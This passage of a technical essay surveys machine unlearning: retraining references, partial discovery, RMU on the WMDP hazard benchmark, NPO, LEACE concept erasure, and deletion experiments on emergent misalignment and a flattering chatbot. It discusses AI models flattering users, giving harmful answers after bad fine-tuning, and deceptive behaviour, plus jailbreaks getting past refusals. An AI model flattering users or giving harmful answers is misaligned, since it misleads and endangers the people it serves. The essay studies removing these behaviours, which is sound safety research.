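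The two goals coincide when the forget set is complete. If a date of birth appears in only one training example, that example is all of S_full. For the developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical solutions, those solutions may also be the complete set. If they were the only source of the model's gain, both definitions require the gain to disappear. This also applies to other derived capabilities that Yoon and colleagues mention, such as lasting habits of style or tool use, if the developer has all the responsible examples.

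Usually the developer has found only some of the corrupted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this situation, called partial discovery. An attacker or a careless labeller has corrupted some of the training examples, and the discovery rate is the fraction of these that the developer has identified. Retraining without the identified examples is the right standard only when the discovery rate is 100%. Below that, the retain set still contains corrupted examples, and the model can learn the fault again from them, as happened in the paper's poisoning tests even at a discovery rate of 80%. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) adds a second measure, regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples have in common. Images that all carry the same planted mark and the same false label are highly regular,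 whereas random labelling errors are not, and a leftover random error does little harm beyond its own example.

Triantafillou and colleagues reject the labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" because both procedures start from data and the labels don't make clear whether they describe what a method receives or what it achieves. If a developer supplies ten examples and the method removes a whole concept, either label could apply. Yoon and colleagues would accept a similar pair of labels, and the separate guarantees and tests they ask for would remove most of this ambiguity.

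### Membership tests and paraphrases

The goal determines which tests are informative. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, for instance by checking whether the model predicts it more confidently than similar records it never trained on. This test suits the case of the woman who withdrew her medical record. If a good attack succeeded before the deletion and fails afterwards, that is evidence that the record's influence is gone.

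The same test can mislead for the flattering chatbot, because the attack might fail on every example in the forget set while the chatbot flatters as before. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that an attack on flattering examples outside the forget set could reveal that the flattery remains, but it might not. Each of the thousand examples in the ridge calculation changes the prediction by only about a millionth, so an attack on any one of them would detect nothing, even in the original model. The engineers would do better to test the chatbot on new conversations and compare it with a model trained without the flattering examples, if they can build one.

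A related problem arises when a method suppresses particular sentences. A language model's probabilities for all possible answers to a question must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model states a fact in one particular sentence 60% of the time, paraphrases it 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. If training cuts the original sentence to 6% and the other two answers grow in proportion, the paraphrase rises to 70.5% and the wrong answer to 23.5%. The original sentence is now a tenth as common, but the model still states the fact 76.5% of the time, compared with 90% before.

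Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. They used TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and negative preference optimization, a gentler form of gradient ascent. One question was which language an author writes in, and the original answer was a sentence saying that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. The procedure reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered "She mainly writes in English."

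Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this is a failure only if the goal was to remove the knowledge and not just one statement of it. But by another comparison in the experiment, the method also fell short of data deletion. Li and colleagues retrained a model without the forget set, and its answers resembled the originals much less than the suppressed model's answers did.

Their remedy is to have the model generate its most confident answers to the forget-set questions and to suppress those as well. When the forget set was a tenth of the data, this raised a small Llama model's score on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness from 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues see the remedy as turning an untraining method into an unlearning one. However, it extends the forgetting only to other answers to the same questions.

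### Moving away from one distribution and staying near another

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, describe the target without a retraining reference. They take two probability distributions: p₁, the kind of data to forget, and p₂, the kind to keep. The task is to edit the training data so that their distribution p satisfies

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts data drawn from another and is zero when the two are the same. The number α sets how far the edited data must be from the unwanted kind, and ε sets how far they may drift from the wanted kind. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.)

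Suppose both kinds of data follow bell curves of width 1, with the unwanted curve centred at 0 and the wanted one at 2. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres. If the dataset contains equal amounts of both, a single curve fitted to it has its centre at 1, half a unit of divergence from each. Deleting all the unwanted data moves the centre to 2. The divergence is then 2 from the unwanted curve and 0 from the wanted one, which corresponds to training without S_full. It is possible to go further. With the centre at 3, the divergence from the unwanted curve is 4.5, but the divergence from the wanted curve is now 0.5. For bell curves of equal width, the lowest possible cost is

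ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))²

once α is at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂). Past that point, each extra bit of distance from the unwanted data does some damage to what the developer wants to keep.

Allouah and colleagues then ask which unwanted examples to delete first. Their basic rule is to start with those farthest from the centre of the wanted data. With two heavily overlapping bell curves, deleting 18% of the unwanted points by this rule had half the effect of deleting all of them, whereas random deletion needed 65%. In CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, they halved a network's accuracy on cats by deleting half the cat pictures; random deletion needed 80% to do the same. Toxic comments were harder to unlearn. A classifier's ability to detect comments containing any of five common profanities hardly changed until about 80% of those comments were deleted. The conference version, *Distributional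 Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, reports deleting 15–82% fewer examples than full deletion and concludes that a small forget set often suffices, although at the low end of that range the developer still has to delete 85% of the unwanted data.

The toxic-comment test also measures the loss of a capability, because the classifier gets worse at recognizing profanity after enough deletion. But engineers who want a chatbot to stop flattering people may well want it to keep recognizing flattery.

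The mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover unwanted data that differ from the rest only in the questions people ask, and not in the right answers. A model trained on the edited data should do worse on the unwanted distribution, but the bound on how much worse subtracts any divergence due to the inputs alone, which in this case is all of it.

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergence with a hypothesis test in which somebody receives a sample and has to say which of two distributions it came from. Telling the edited data from the unwanted data must be at least as easy as telling apart a chosen benchmark pair of distributions, meaning that for every rate of false alarms, the lowest possible rate of misses is no higher than it is for the benchmark pair. Telling the edited data from the wanted data must be at least as hard as telling apart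 a second benchmark pair. This definition implies the earlier one and is easier to interpret. But Pandey and Kulkarni, like Allouah and colleagues, start with samples already sorted into unwanted and wanted. They show how to choose among identified examples, while the engineers' difficulty is identifying them.

### One sample, several behaviours

Triantafillou and colleagues remark that a forget set that is only part of S_full does not uniquely specify the behaviour. No method can therefore satisfy their definition for every behaviour a forget set might represent. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flattering replies praise bad business plans, and the forget set consists of ten of those. If the behaviour is praising bad business plans, the reference model trains on the other 900 replies and has a weight of 0.9989. If the behaviour is flattery in general, the reference weight is 0. The method receives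 the same model, data and ten examples in both cases, so it can't match both references unless the developer supplies something besides the examples.

Ordinary learning faces a similar difficulty, since any finite set of examples fits many rules. It works because learning algorithms are biased towards some rules over others, and Triantafillou and colleagues hope for forgetting algorithms with similarly suitable biases. But researchers can test a learner on new examples drawn from the same population. To test a forgetting method, someone has to choose the new examples, and must therefore first decide whether, say, overpraising a poem is part of the behaviour.

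It helps if the forget set is a random sample of the corrupted examples, as Goel and colleagues assume. Developers could get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the dataset. Engineers who instead search their data for the phrase "brilliant idea" get a sample of the crudest flattery. Goel and colleagues also consider using the identified examples to find the others, but warn that this may be impossible when the identified set is small and the corruption is hard to detect. In their setting, which examples belong to S_full is a historical fact, because an attacker altered certain images and left the rest alone. The boundary is less clear for flattery, since replies flatter by degrees and some agree with the user because the user is right.

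Examples of what to keep can supply some of the missing information. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models forget the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle in 1986. Their dataset listed 25 facts about the disaster to forget and nearby facts to keep, such as the date of the shuttle's first flight and the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. One method they tested, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained examples. When they used GradDiff with an older dataset that marked the boundary less finely, the model still revealed 16% of the facts under at least one phrasing, and its accuracy on the retained questions fell from 51.1% to 23.8%. With the new dataset, it revealed 4% and its accuracy was 45.2%. Models trained with most of the other methods also revealed fewer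 facts, although one method still left every fact recoverable.

Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set defines the effective forget set. They trained models to refuse or fail to answer, not to match a retrained model, so the result doesn't show that anyone has met the definition above. It does suggest that how far a method's forgetting extends depends on where people draw the boundary. Yoon and colleagues would call that a policy decision, and they seem right about this.

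### Edge detection, topics and values

Even a perfectly described behaviour may have no S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues concede this for very general capabilities such as edge detection (finding the boundaries between regions of an image), which they place outside the scope of their definition. Nearly every photograph contains edges, so nearly every photograph helps to teach edge detection. A developer who left them all out would have almost nothing to train on, and the reference would be close to an untrained network.

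A topic is much easier to handle than a behaviour. People would mostly agree on which documents are about the Challenger disaster, and a model trained without them would otherwise be normal.

Values resemble topics when people judge a model's outputs. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) builds its forget set from a model's own deceptions, which people can judge one by one, and tests whether benign uses survive. The removal turned out to be shallow. Triantafillou and colleagues cite another experiment in which a model that had unlearned the steps for theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb. They interpret this as the model unlearning, from a few examples, a general readiness to give harmful answers.

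But S_full consists of training examples, and in this respect deception is less like a topic. A model writes its own deceptions after training, so they may not be in the training data. The same may be true of many forget sets for language models, because researchers often work with models whose training data they can't see. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest widening their definition to allow such forget sets. Researchers would still have to leave the right examples out of the reference model's training data.

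It isn't obvious which examples belong in S_full. A novel in which a courtier flatters a king may teach a model to recognize flattery without making it flatter anyone. Ratings from people who slightly preferred agreeable answers may do far more to produce the habit, even if no single answer looks like flattery. Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case, since much of the harmful behaviour looks nothing like the narrow set of examples that caused it. Choosing examples that resemble the behaviour can therefore miss the cause, while choosing the examples that cause it requires the developer to know the causes already.

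Whether a value is more like a topic or edge detection therefore depends on how the model acquired it. If the chatbot began to flatter people only after one round of fine-tuning, the data from that round can serve as S_full, and the definition works about as well as it does for the Challenger disaster. If the habit also draws on pretraining, where people agree, encourage each other and soften bad news in millions of conversations, it is closer to edge detection, because a model trained without those conversations would differ from the original in much more than its flattery.

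## The view that only the resulting behaviour matters

Many people who work on AI safety and on AI products would do without a retraining reference. They judge a forgetting method by what the model does afterwards, regardless of which examples taught it the unwanted behaviour. On this view, the engineers with the flattering chatbot could stop searching for the thousand examples, and their work would be finished once the chatbot no longer flattered people.

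In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider it important to remove the influence of data when protecting intellectual property, but more practical to remove capabilities when the aim is safety. One of their examples is a project that tried to stop a model from producing *Harry Potter* content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. Deleting the novels would have left the other sources, and Liu and colleagues note that developers sometimes cannot work out which training examples to delete.

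The case is stronger for dangerous knowledge. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack does the same harm wherever the model learned the information. The relevant facts may be scattered across thousands of textbooks and papers with legitimate uses, and a team that wants to make a downloaded model safer often has no access to its training data. Yoon and colleagues prefer to call removing such knowledge "policy-driven removal" rather than unlearning, but they accept that it meets real needs and often doesn't require the training data.

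### What WMDP measures

The best-known example of this approach is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a method for lowering a model's score on it. The researchers saw weaknesses in existing safeguards. Attackers can get round a model's training to refuse by wording their prompts carefully, and if a developer leaves hazardous text out of the training data, someone can put it back by fine-tuning. They therefore propose that a company remove hazardous knowledge just before it puts a model online, so that an attacker who got past the refusals would find nothing dangerous to extract.

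WMDP contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Li and colleagues couldn't publish a list of truly dangerous facts, so they sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge, such as basic cell biology. Red is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as how to make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. Yellow lies in between and includes expert-level virology. All the questions test yellow knowledge that leads up to red knowledge, resembles it or is a component of it. Li and colleagues hope that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack much of the red.

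A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Random guessing gives 25%, and researchers usually treat a score near that as success. A score of 5% would be a bad sign, since a model would have to recognize the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A model that had never trained on hazardous text might well score above 25% if general knowledge let it rule out some wrong options, so the 25% target is a decision about what the model should be able to do rather than an estimate of what it would have been like without that text.

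The forget set also differs from those in the earlier definitions. It serves only to indicate a topic, so it doesn't matter whether the model trained on any of the documents in it. For biology, Li and colleagues used PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, to collect the research papers that the test questions were based on. For computer security, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept the most relevant passages. They withheld the test questions from the forgetting method because they wanted it to remove a whole area of knowledge from a limited sample. The "retain set" in such work is also defined loosely, as ordinary text on which the model should behave as before.

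Researchers still use this arrangement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and compares its new method with the one Li and colleagues proposed.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

The simplest methods work on the probability of particular answers. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to answer y after prompt x. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, lowers this probability for the forget set by minimizing

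L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang et al., 2022) found that gradient ascent on chosen passages made language models forget them, with little or no loss of general performance in the larger models. Forgetting the passages in successive groups worked better than forgetting them all at once.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. In a simple classifier, each step lowers the score of the right answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. This factor rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the method acts most strongly on examples the model has already unlearned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used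 gradient ascent to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, the model briefly came closer to a model retrained without them, but its general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, comes from a common way of fine-tuning assistants. Developers give the model pairs of replies to the same prompt and train it to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. NPO keeps only the rejected replies, which here are the answers to forget. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, NPO minimizes

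L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

The positive number β controls how soon the push on each example weakens. NPO multiplies the push from gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. With β very close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

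The difference adds up over many steps. Suppose a step at full strength lowers the log probability of an answer by 0.1. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent lowers it by 100, making the answer about 10⁴³ times less likely. NPO with β = 1 lowers it by about 5.3, making the answer about 200 times less likely. The smaller reduction is enough for most purposes, and the larger one is likely to damage much else in the model. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple model, that NPO moves away from the starting point exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO methods were the first to give reasonable results when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth.

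Zhang and colleagues wanted to match a retrained model, so their goal was data deletion. A developer who only wants certain answers to disappear can use the same procedure and ignore the retrained model. This may be why surveys classify the method differently. Another overview titled *SoK*, this one about unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), sorts methods by intention and lists gradient ascent and NPO among those that aim at removal. Yoon and colleagues list both methods under suppression, because both methods change output probabilities and don't guarantee anything about the data's influence.

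### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues proposed with WMDP, targets the model's internal processing rather than its output probabilities. As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Later layers use these numbers to predict the next token. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and its usual activations for everything else.

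The developer first picks a layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The next step is to draw a random direction u, which stays the same throughout, and multiply it by a large number c. Let h(t) be the activations that the model now produces for token t at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) the activations in the frozen copy. Training then minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

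The first loss moves the activations for hazardous text towards the same arbitrary point. The second penalizes any change in the activations for ordinary text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose each token had only two activations and c·u were the point (6, 8). A token in a virology paper with activations (1, 2) would have a loss of 5² + 6² = 61, which training could reduce by moving the activations towards (6, 8). A token in an encyclopedia article with activations (2, 1) would start with no loss, and any change to its activations would add some. The virology token's activations would end up more than four times as large as before and carry almost no information about the token to the later layers. Li and colleagues change the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

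They tested RMU on three openly available models. Their measure of general knowledge was MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

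The hazard scores fell most of the way to 25%, while general-knowledge scores fell by at most two points. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three older methods lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and reduced the general-knowledge score by almost seven points.

However, the averages hide sharp drops on the virology and computer security exams, even though those exams test introductory knowledge. Scores on college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and so did not indicate where hazardous biology ends. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on text so close to the hazardous material restored some of the hazardous knowledge. They left chemistry out of the experiment because they doubted that the benefit would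 outweigh the damage.

An RMU model would fail the standards in the two earlier views. A model retrained without virology papers would process a virology question like any other unfamiliar text and give a plausible, perhaps wrong, answer. It wouldn't produce outsized activations or answer with gibberish, as Yi-34B sometimes did after RMU. People who hold the behavioural view can accept this difference as long as the knowledge doesn't come back. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

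### Erasing a concept

Linear concept erasure comes with a proof, but the proof covers a narrower claim. Belrose and colleagues developed the standard version in *LEACE* (2023). It edits a model's activations as the model runs, without changing the weights, so that simple classifiers can no longer detect a chosen concept in the activations. The developer supplies labelled activations, such as those for short biographies labelled with each person's gender.

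The method guarantees that a linear classifier, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, cannot predict the label with a lower average loss than it would get by making the same prediction every time. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual losses for training such classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activations, so if the averages are equal, so are the average scores.

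Many edits would make the averages equal, and setting every activation to zero is one of them. LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a list of activations and μ is the overall average. W rescales x − μ so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The edit subtracts the result from x. It was tested on the activations of BERT, an early language model, as it processed biographies. After the edit, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

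Erasure can satisfy this guarantee and still leave the groups distinguishable. Suppose that after erasure everyone in group A has an activation of 0, while half of group B has −1 and the other half has +1. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds. But a classifier that checks whether the activation is far from 0 identifies the group every time. Even a linear rule that assigns everyone above 0.5 to group B is right for three quarters of people, if the groups are the same size. The guarantee allows this because it covers only convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Most layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the model might still use a concept that linear classifiers can't detect.

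He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) add that the guarantee applies to the data used to calculate the edit, but not necessarily to new data. They also found that an erased concept can remain detectable within subgroups. In their hospital X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE had erased the chest tube from the image data, an attacker trying to detect the tube across all patients did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could still detect who had a tube.

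Concept erasure can nevertheless handle targets that have no usable forget set. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models, one layer after another, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Nearly every sentence helps to teach parts of speech, so, as with edge detection, training a model without the relevant examples would make no sense. But the erasure made the models worse at predicting text. The largest LLaMA model's average prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions made no measurable difference. A model can apparently depend heavily on a concept that pervades its training data.

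### Where to draw the boundary

Without the retrained model as a reference, the developer again faces the questions about Stephen King and Paris that Yoon and colleagues avoid by fixing a forget set. If a model must not help anyone build a bomb, the developer has to decide whether it should withhold only detailed instructions or also lose the chemistry behind them. Single facts are no easier to remove, because users can infer them by combining other statements. To hide that Paris is the capital of France, the developer has to suppress either the statement that the French parliament sits in Paris or the statement that it sits in the capital, if not both, and then other statements that imply the suppressed one. Removing everything written about King would also remove a good part of the history of horror fiction and film.

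Liu and colleagues describe the difficulty as deciding when facts imply one another. A map of how facts connect would help, but Yoon and colleagues point out that someone would still have to choose how far to follow the connections.

Li and colleagues deliberately draw a wide boundary, removing yellow knowledge to get rid of red knowledge and accepting some loss of legitimate virology. To limit the harm, they chose questions mainly about attack rather than defence, and they suggest that companies give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model. This is sensible, but it means that the right boundary depends partly on who is using the model, and changing the weights cannot settle that.

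Even a wide boundary may not be enough. According to Bogen and colleagues, a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing the whole curriculum would prevent this but make the model useless for ordinary chemistry.

Data deletion has part of this problem too. Suppose a man asks a company to remove his pictures from an image generator's training data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the company should delete only the pictures that show him alone, or also family photographs and pictures in which he appears in the background. The retraining reference doesn't determine which pictures to delete. This seems a smaller problem than the one with chemistry, because a photograph is a definite object that a company can keep or delete.

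### Removal, suppression and what a model can work out

Bogen and colleagues criticise all three views. They argue that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs serve different purposes, and that neither can replace the other.

Their Spiderman example of removal without suppression has a real counterpart in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs of him, such as ones from Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like him. A company that deleted every studio image of Mickey Mouse and retrained its model could honestly say it had removed the data, but might still face a copyright claim over the outputs.

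Suppression has the opposite limitation. A filter that blocks pictures of Mickey Mouse wouldn't satisfy a law that required a company to remove the pictures from training. The filter also has to recognize Mickey Mouse, so its developers probably trained it on pictures of him. The system as a whole would then still contain the information the company wanted to remove.

Neither approach controls what a model can work out from the information that remains. If a user pastes a deleted document into the prompt, the model can reason about it as if it had never been deleted. Another user may already have most of the information for a dangerous project and need only an explanation of one ordinary chemical reaction, which is harmless in itself and which no reasonable boundary would exclude.

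This weakens the claim that a jailbroken model is safe once it has lost its hazardous knowledge. The claim holds best for a novice who supplies no information, and less well for someone who can supply a few relevant papers. It probably also weakens as models get better at reasoning, because they can do more with what a user supplies. WMDP can't measure this problem because its multiple-choice format doesn't let users add information.

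### When not answering is enough

People who hold the behavioural view can reply that they never promised to control everything a determined user might do. In most products, the risk is that a user asks for private data or unsafe instructions and receives them. A system that reliably declines such requests avoids that risk, whatever remains in its weights.

The law sometimes takes the same approach. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. It required Google to hide the links in the versions of its search engine for EU countries but, as Bogen and colleagues read the ruling, not necessarily to delete the underlying data. They concede that in many cases the parties care mainly about suppressing outputs. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression, while data protection law may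 demand removal. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs, but say it is not enough when the complaint is about influence, as with the mathematical solutions, or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model.

That last condition depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, watch for misuse and decide who may fine-tune it. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters or train it further. The model's behaviour then includes whatever it does after strangers modify it, so even a developer who cares only about behaviour has to care about what the weights contain. The behavioural view is therefore much more convincing for hosted models than for downloadable ones.

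This view is also easier to apply to knowledge than to dispositions. A model can decline a question about a virus, but every reply a chatbot gives has some manner. If engineers train it to stop calling business plans brilliant, it may still give way whenever a user pushes back, and they will find out only if they test for that. The view sets the right goal, but engineers can test only a sample of the situations in which the chatbot might flatter someone.

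Some of the disagreement among the three views is about the word "unlearning", but much of it depends on facts. Data deletion can help the chatbot's engineers only if deleting the examples they find causes a noticeable drop in a tendency that many other examples support. Data filtering is a good alternative to later removal if a model that never trained on hazardous text lacks the hazardous ability. Methods such as RMU do more than make a model refuse only if the knowledge they target stays gone after a relearning test, which briefly trains the model further to see whether the knowledge comes back unusually fast. For flattery and emergent misalignment, the question is whether developers can remove values and character traits at all, or only train a model not to show them. Removing one kind of content while sparing the other would be much easier if models stored specific facts separately from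 general abilities and tendencies.

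## Whether deleting examples removes a tendency that many examples support

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can delete some examples, train the model again and see what changes. For the fine-tuning stage, the new model is the retraining reference, so the results don't depend on how well any forgetting method works. If the tendency survives, even perfect data deletion leaves it in place, though Yoon and colleagues would still count the deletion as a success.

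### Bad career advice

Much of this research uses emergent misalignment because researchers can produce it reliably. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training examples explained that the flawed code was for teaching. Researchers later produced the same effect by training models on wrong medical advice, and found that harmless versions of the same data did not cause a comparable effect.

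Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values. They counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. More than 95% of the model's answers were acceptable before the fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

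That figure partly measures bad advice on new subjects. The model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, and less often to questions further from the training data, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples using an approximation to influence functions. Such estimates can be wrong for deep networks, so the researchers checked the ranking by deleting examples and retraining. For each deletion, they trained twelve models, one for each combination of four random starting points and three data orders.

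| Training data | Examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the bad advice | 5,900 | about 45% |
| A random 20% deleted | 4,720 | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% deleted | 4,720 | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% deleted | 4,720 | almost 55% |

The random deletion result fits the ridge regression example, where going from 5,900 supporting examples to 4,720 lowers the weight by only 0.00004. The last row does not fit, because deleting the weakest fifth of the bad advice made the model almost ten percentage points worse. In ridge regression, all the examples of a pattern count equally, so deleting some can never strengthen the pattern.

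The least influential examples are mild, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. In one of the most influential, a digital strategist who asks about courses is advised to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random. The influential examples tend to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but Paulo and colleagues found that these qualities explain only part of the ranking. Choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was also a poor guide in this dataset, where deleting the fifth of examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

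A developer also can't simply reuse another model's ranking. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the calculation on one model with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Rankings from other models still helped, but generally less than the model's own.

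### What 295 examples can sustain

The runs on small parts of the data are stronger evidence that deleting examples can fail to remove a tendency. Paulo and colleagues found that models trained on a random 5% of the bad advice (295 of 5,900 examples) were slightly more misaligned than models trained on all of it. An engineer could therefore find and delete the other 5,605 examples, retrain the model, and see no improvement.

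The result depends on which 295 examples remain. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another gave about 20%. Even 20% is several times the rate before fine-tuning, so a deletion that missed only fairly weak examples could still leave a noticeable tendency.

Models trained on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, showed little misalignment. But training went through the data once, 16 examples at a time, so these models received only four updates, and the step size took ten updates to reach its full value. The result therefore doesn't show that 59 examples are safe to leave behind. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the full run's number of updates, the most influential 1% restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it.

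So few examples may be enough because the model had already learned to imitate harmful characters during pretraining. If so, the bad advice only has to make an existing character more active, and a few hundred examples may do that as well as several thousand. Most of the examples behind the tendency would then be in the pretraining data, where nobody in these experiments deleted anything.

The 295 examples did have one great advantage because the model trained on nothing else, whereas a company's fine-tuning data would normally consist mostly of good examples.

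### When good examples outnumber the bad

The ridge regression example can include good examples too. Suppose n examples have a target of 1, for showing the tendency, and m others have the same feature but a target of 0, for not showing it. The procedure now minimizes

n(1 − w)² + m·w² + w²

and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = n/(n + m + 1)

The weight is 0.997 with 295 bad examples and no good ones, but 0.027 with 163 bad examples and 5,837 good ones. When the data includes good examples, the weight depends on the bad examples' share of the data rather than their number.

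Rosser and Lee got a similar result in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, ranked all 12,000 by several methods, deleted the top 6,000 in each ranking, and retrained.

| How they chose 6,000 examples to delete | Bad examples left | Share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
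| No deletion | 6,000 | 50% | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's activations | 1,942 | 32% | 6.1% |
| A classifier on the activations | 1,417 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Another language model's judgement | 163 | 3% | 0% |
| The true labels | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With 163 bad examples left, none of the model's 800 test answers was misaligned. In another run, Paulo and colleagues started with a mixture that was half good advice and trained a model on only the 20% of examples with the lowest influence scores. About 4% of those examples were bad, and this model wasn't misaligned either. A model trained on a random 20% of the same mixture was misaligned.

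So deletion can remove emergent misalignment when plenty of good data remain and the developer finds nearly all the bad examples. But the ridge formula is only a rough guide. Random deletion kept the share of bad examples at one half, but the misalignment rate fell by almost five points, so the number of bad examples may matter too. Deletion by activations left more bad examples than deletion by influence functions, yet it halved the rate of misaligned answers, presumably because it removed more of the examples that caused the misalignment.

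### Scoring examples against a direction inside the model

Ordinary influence functions measure influence on a particular answer, which can give misleading results. In one test, a model advised a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The training examples scored as influential were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures influence on the trait behind the answer.

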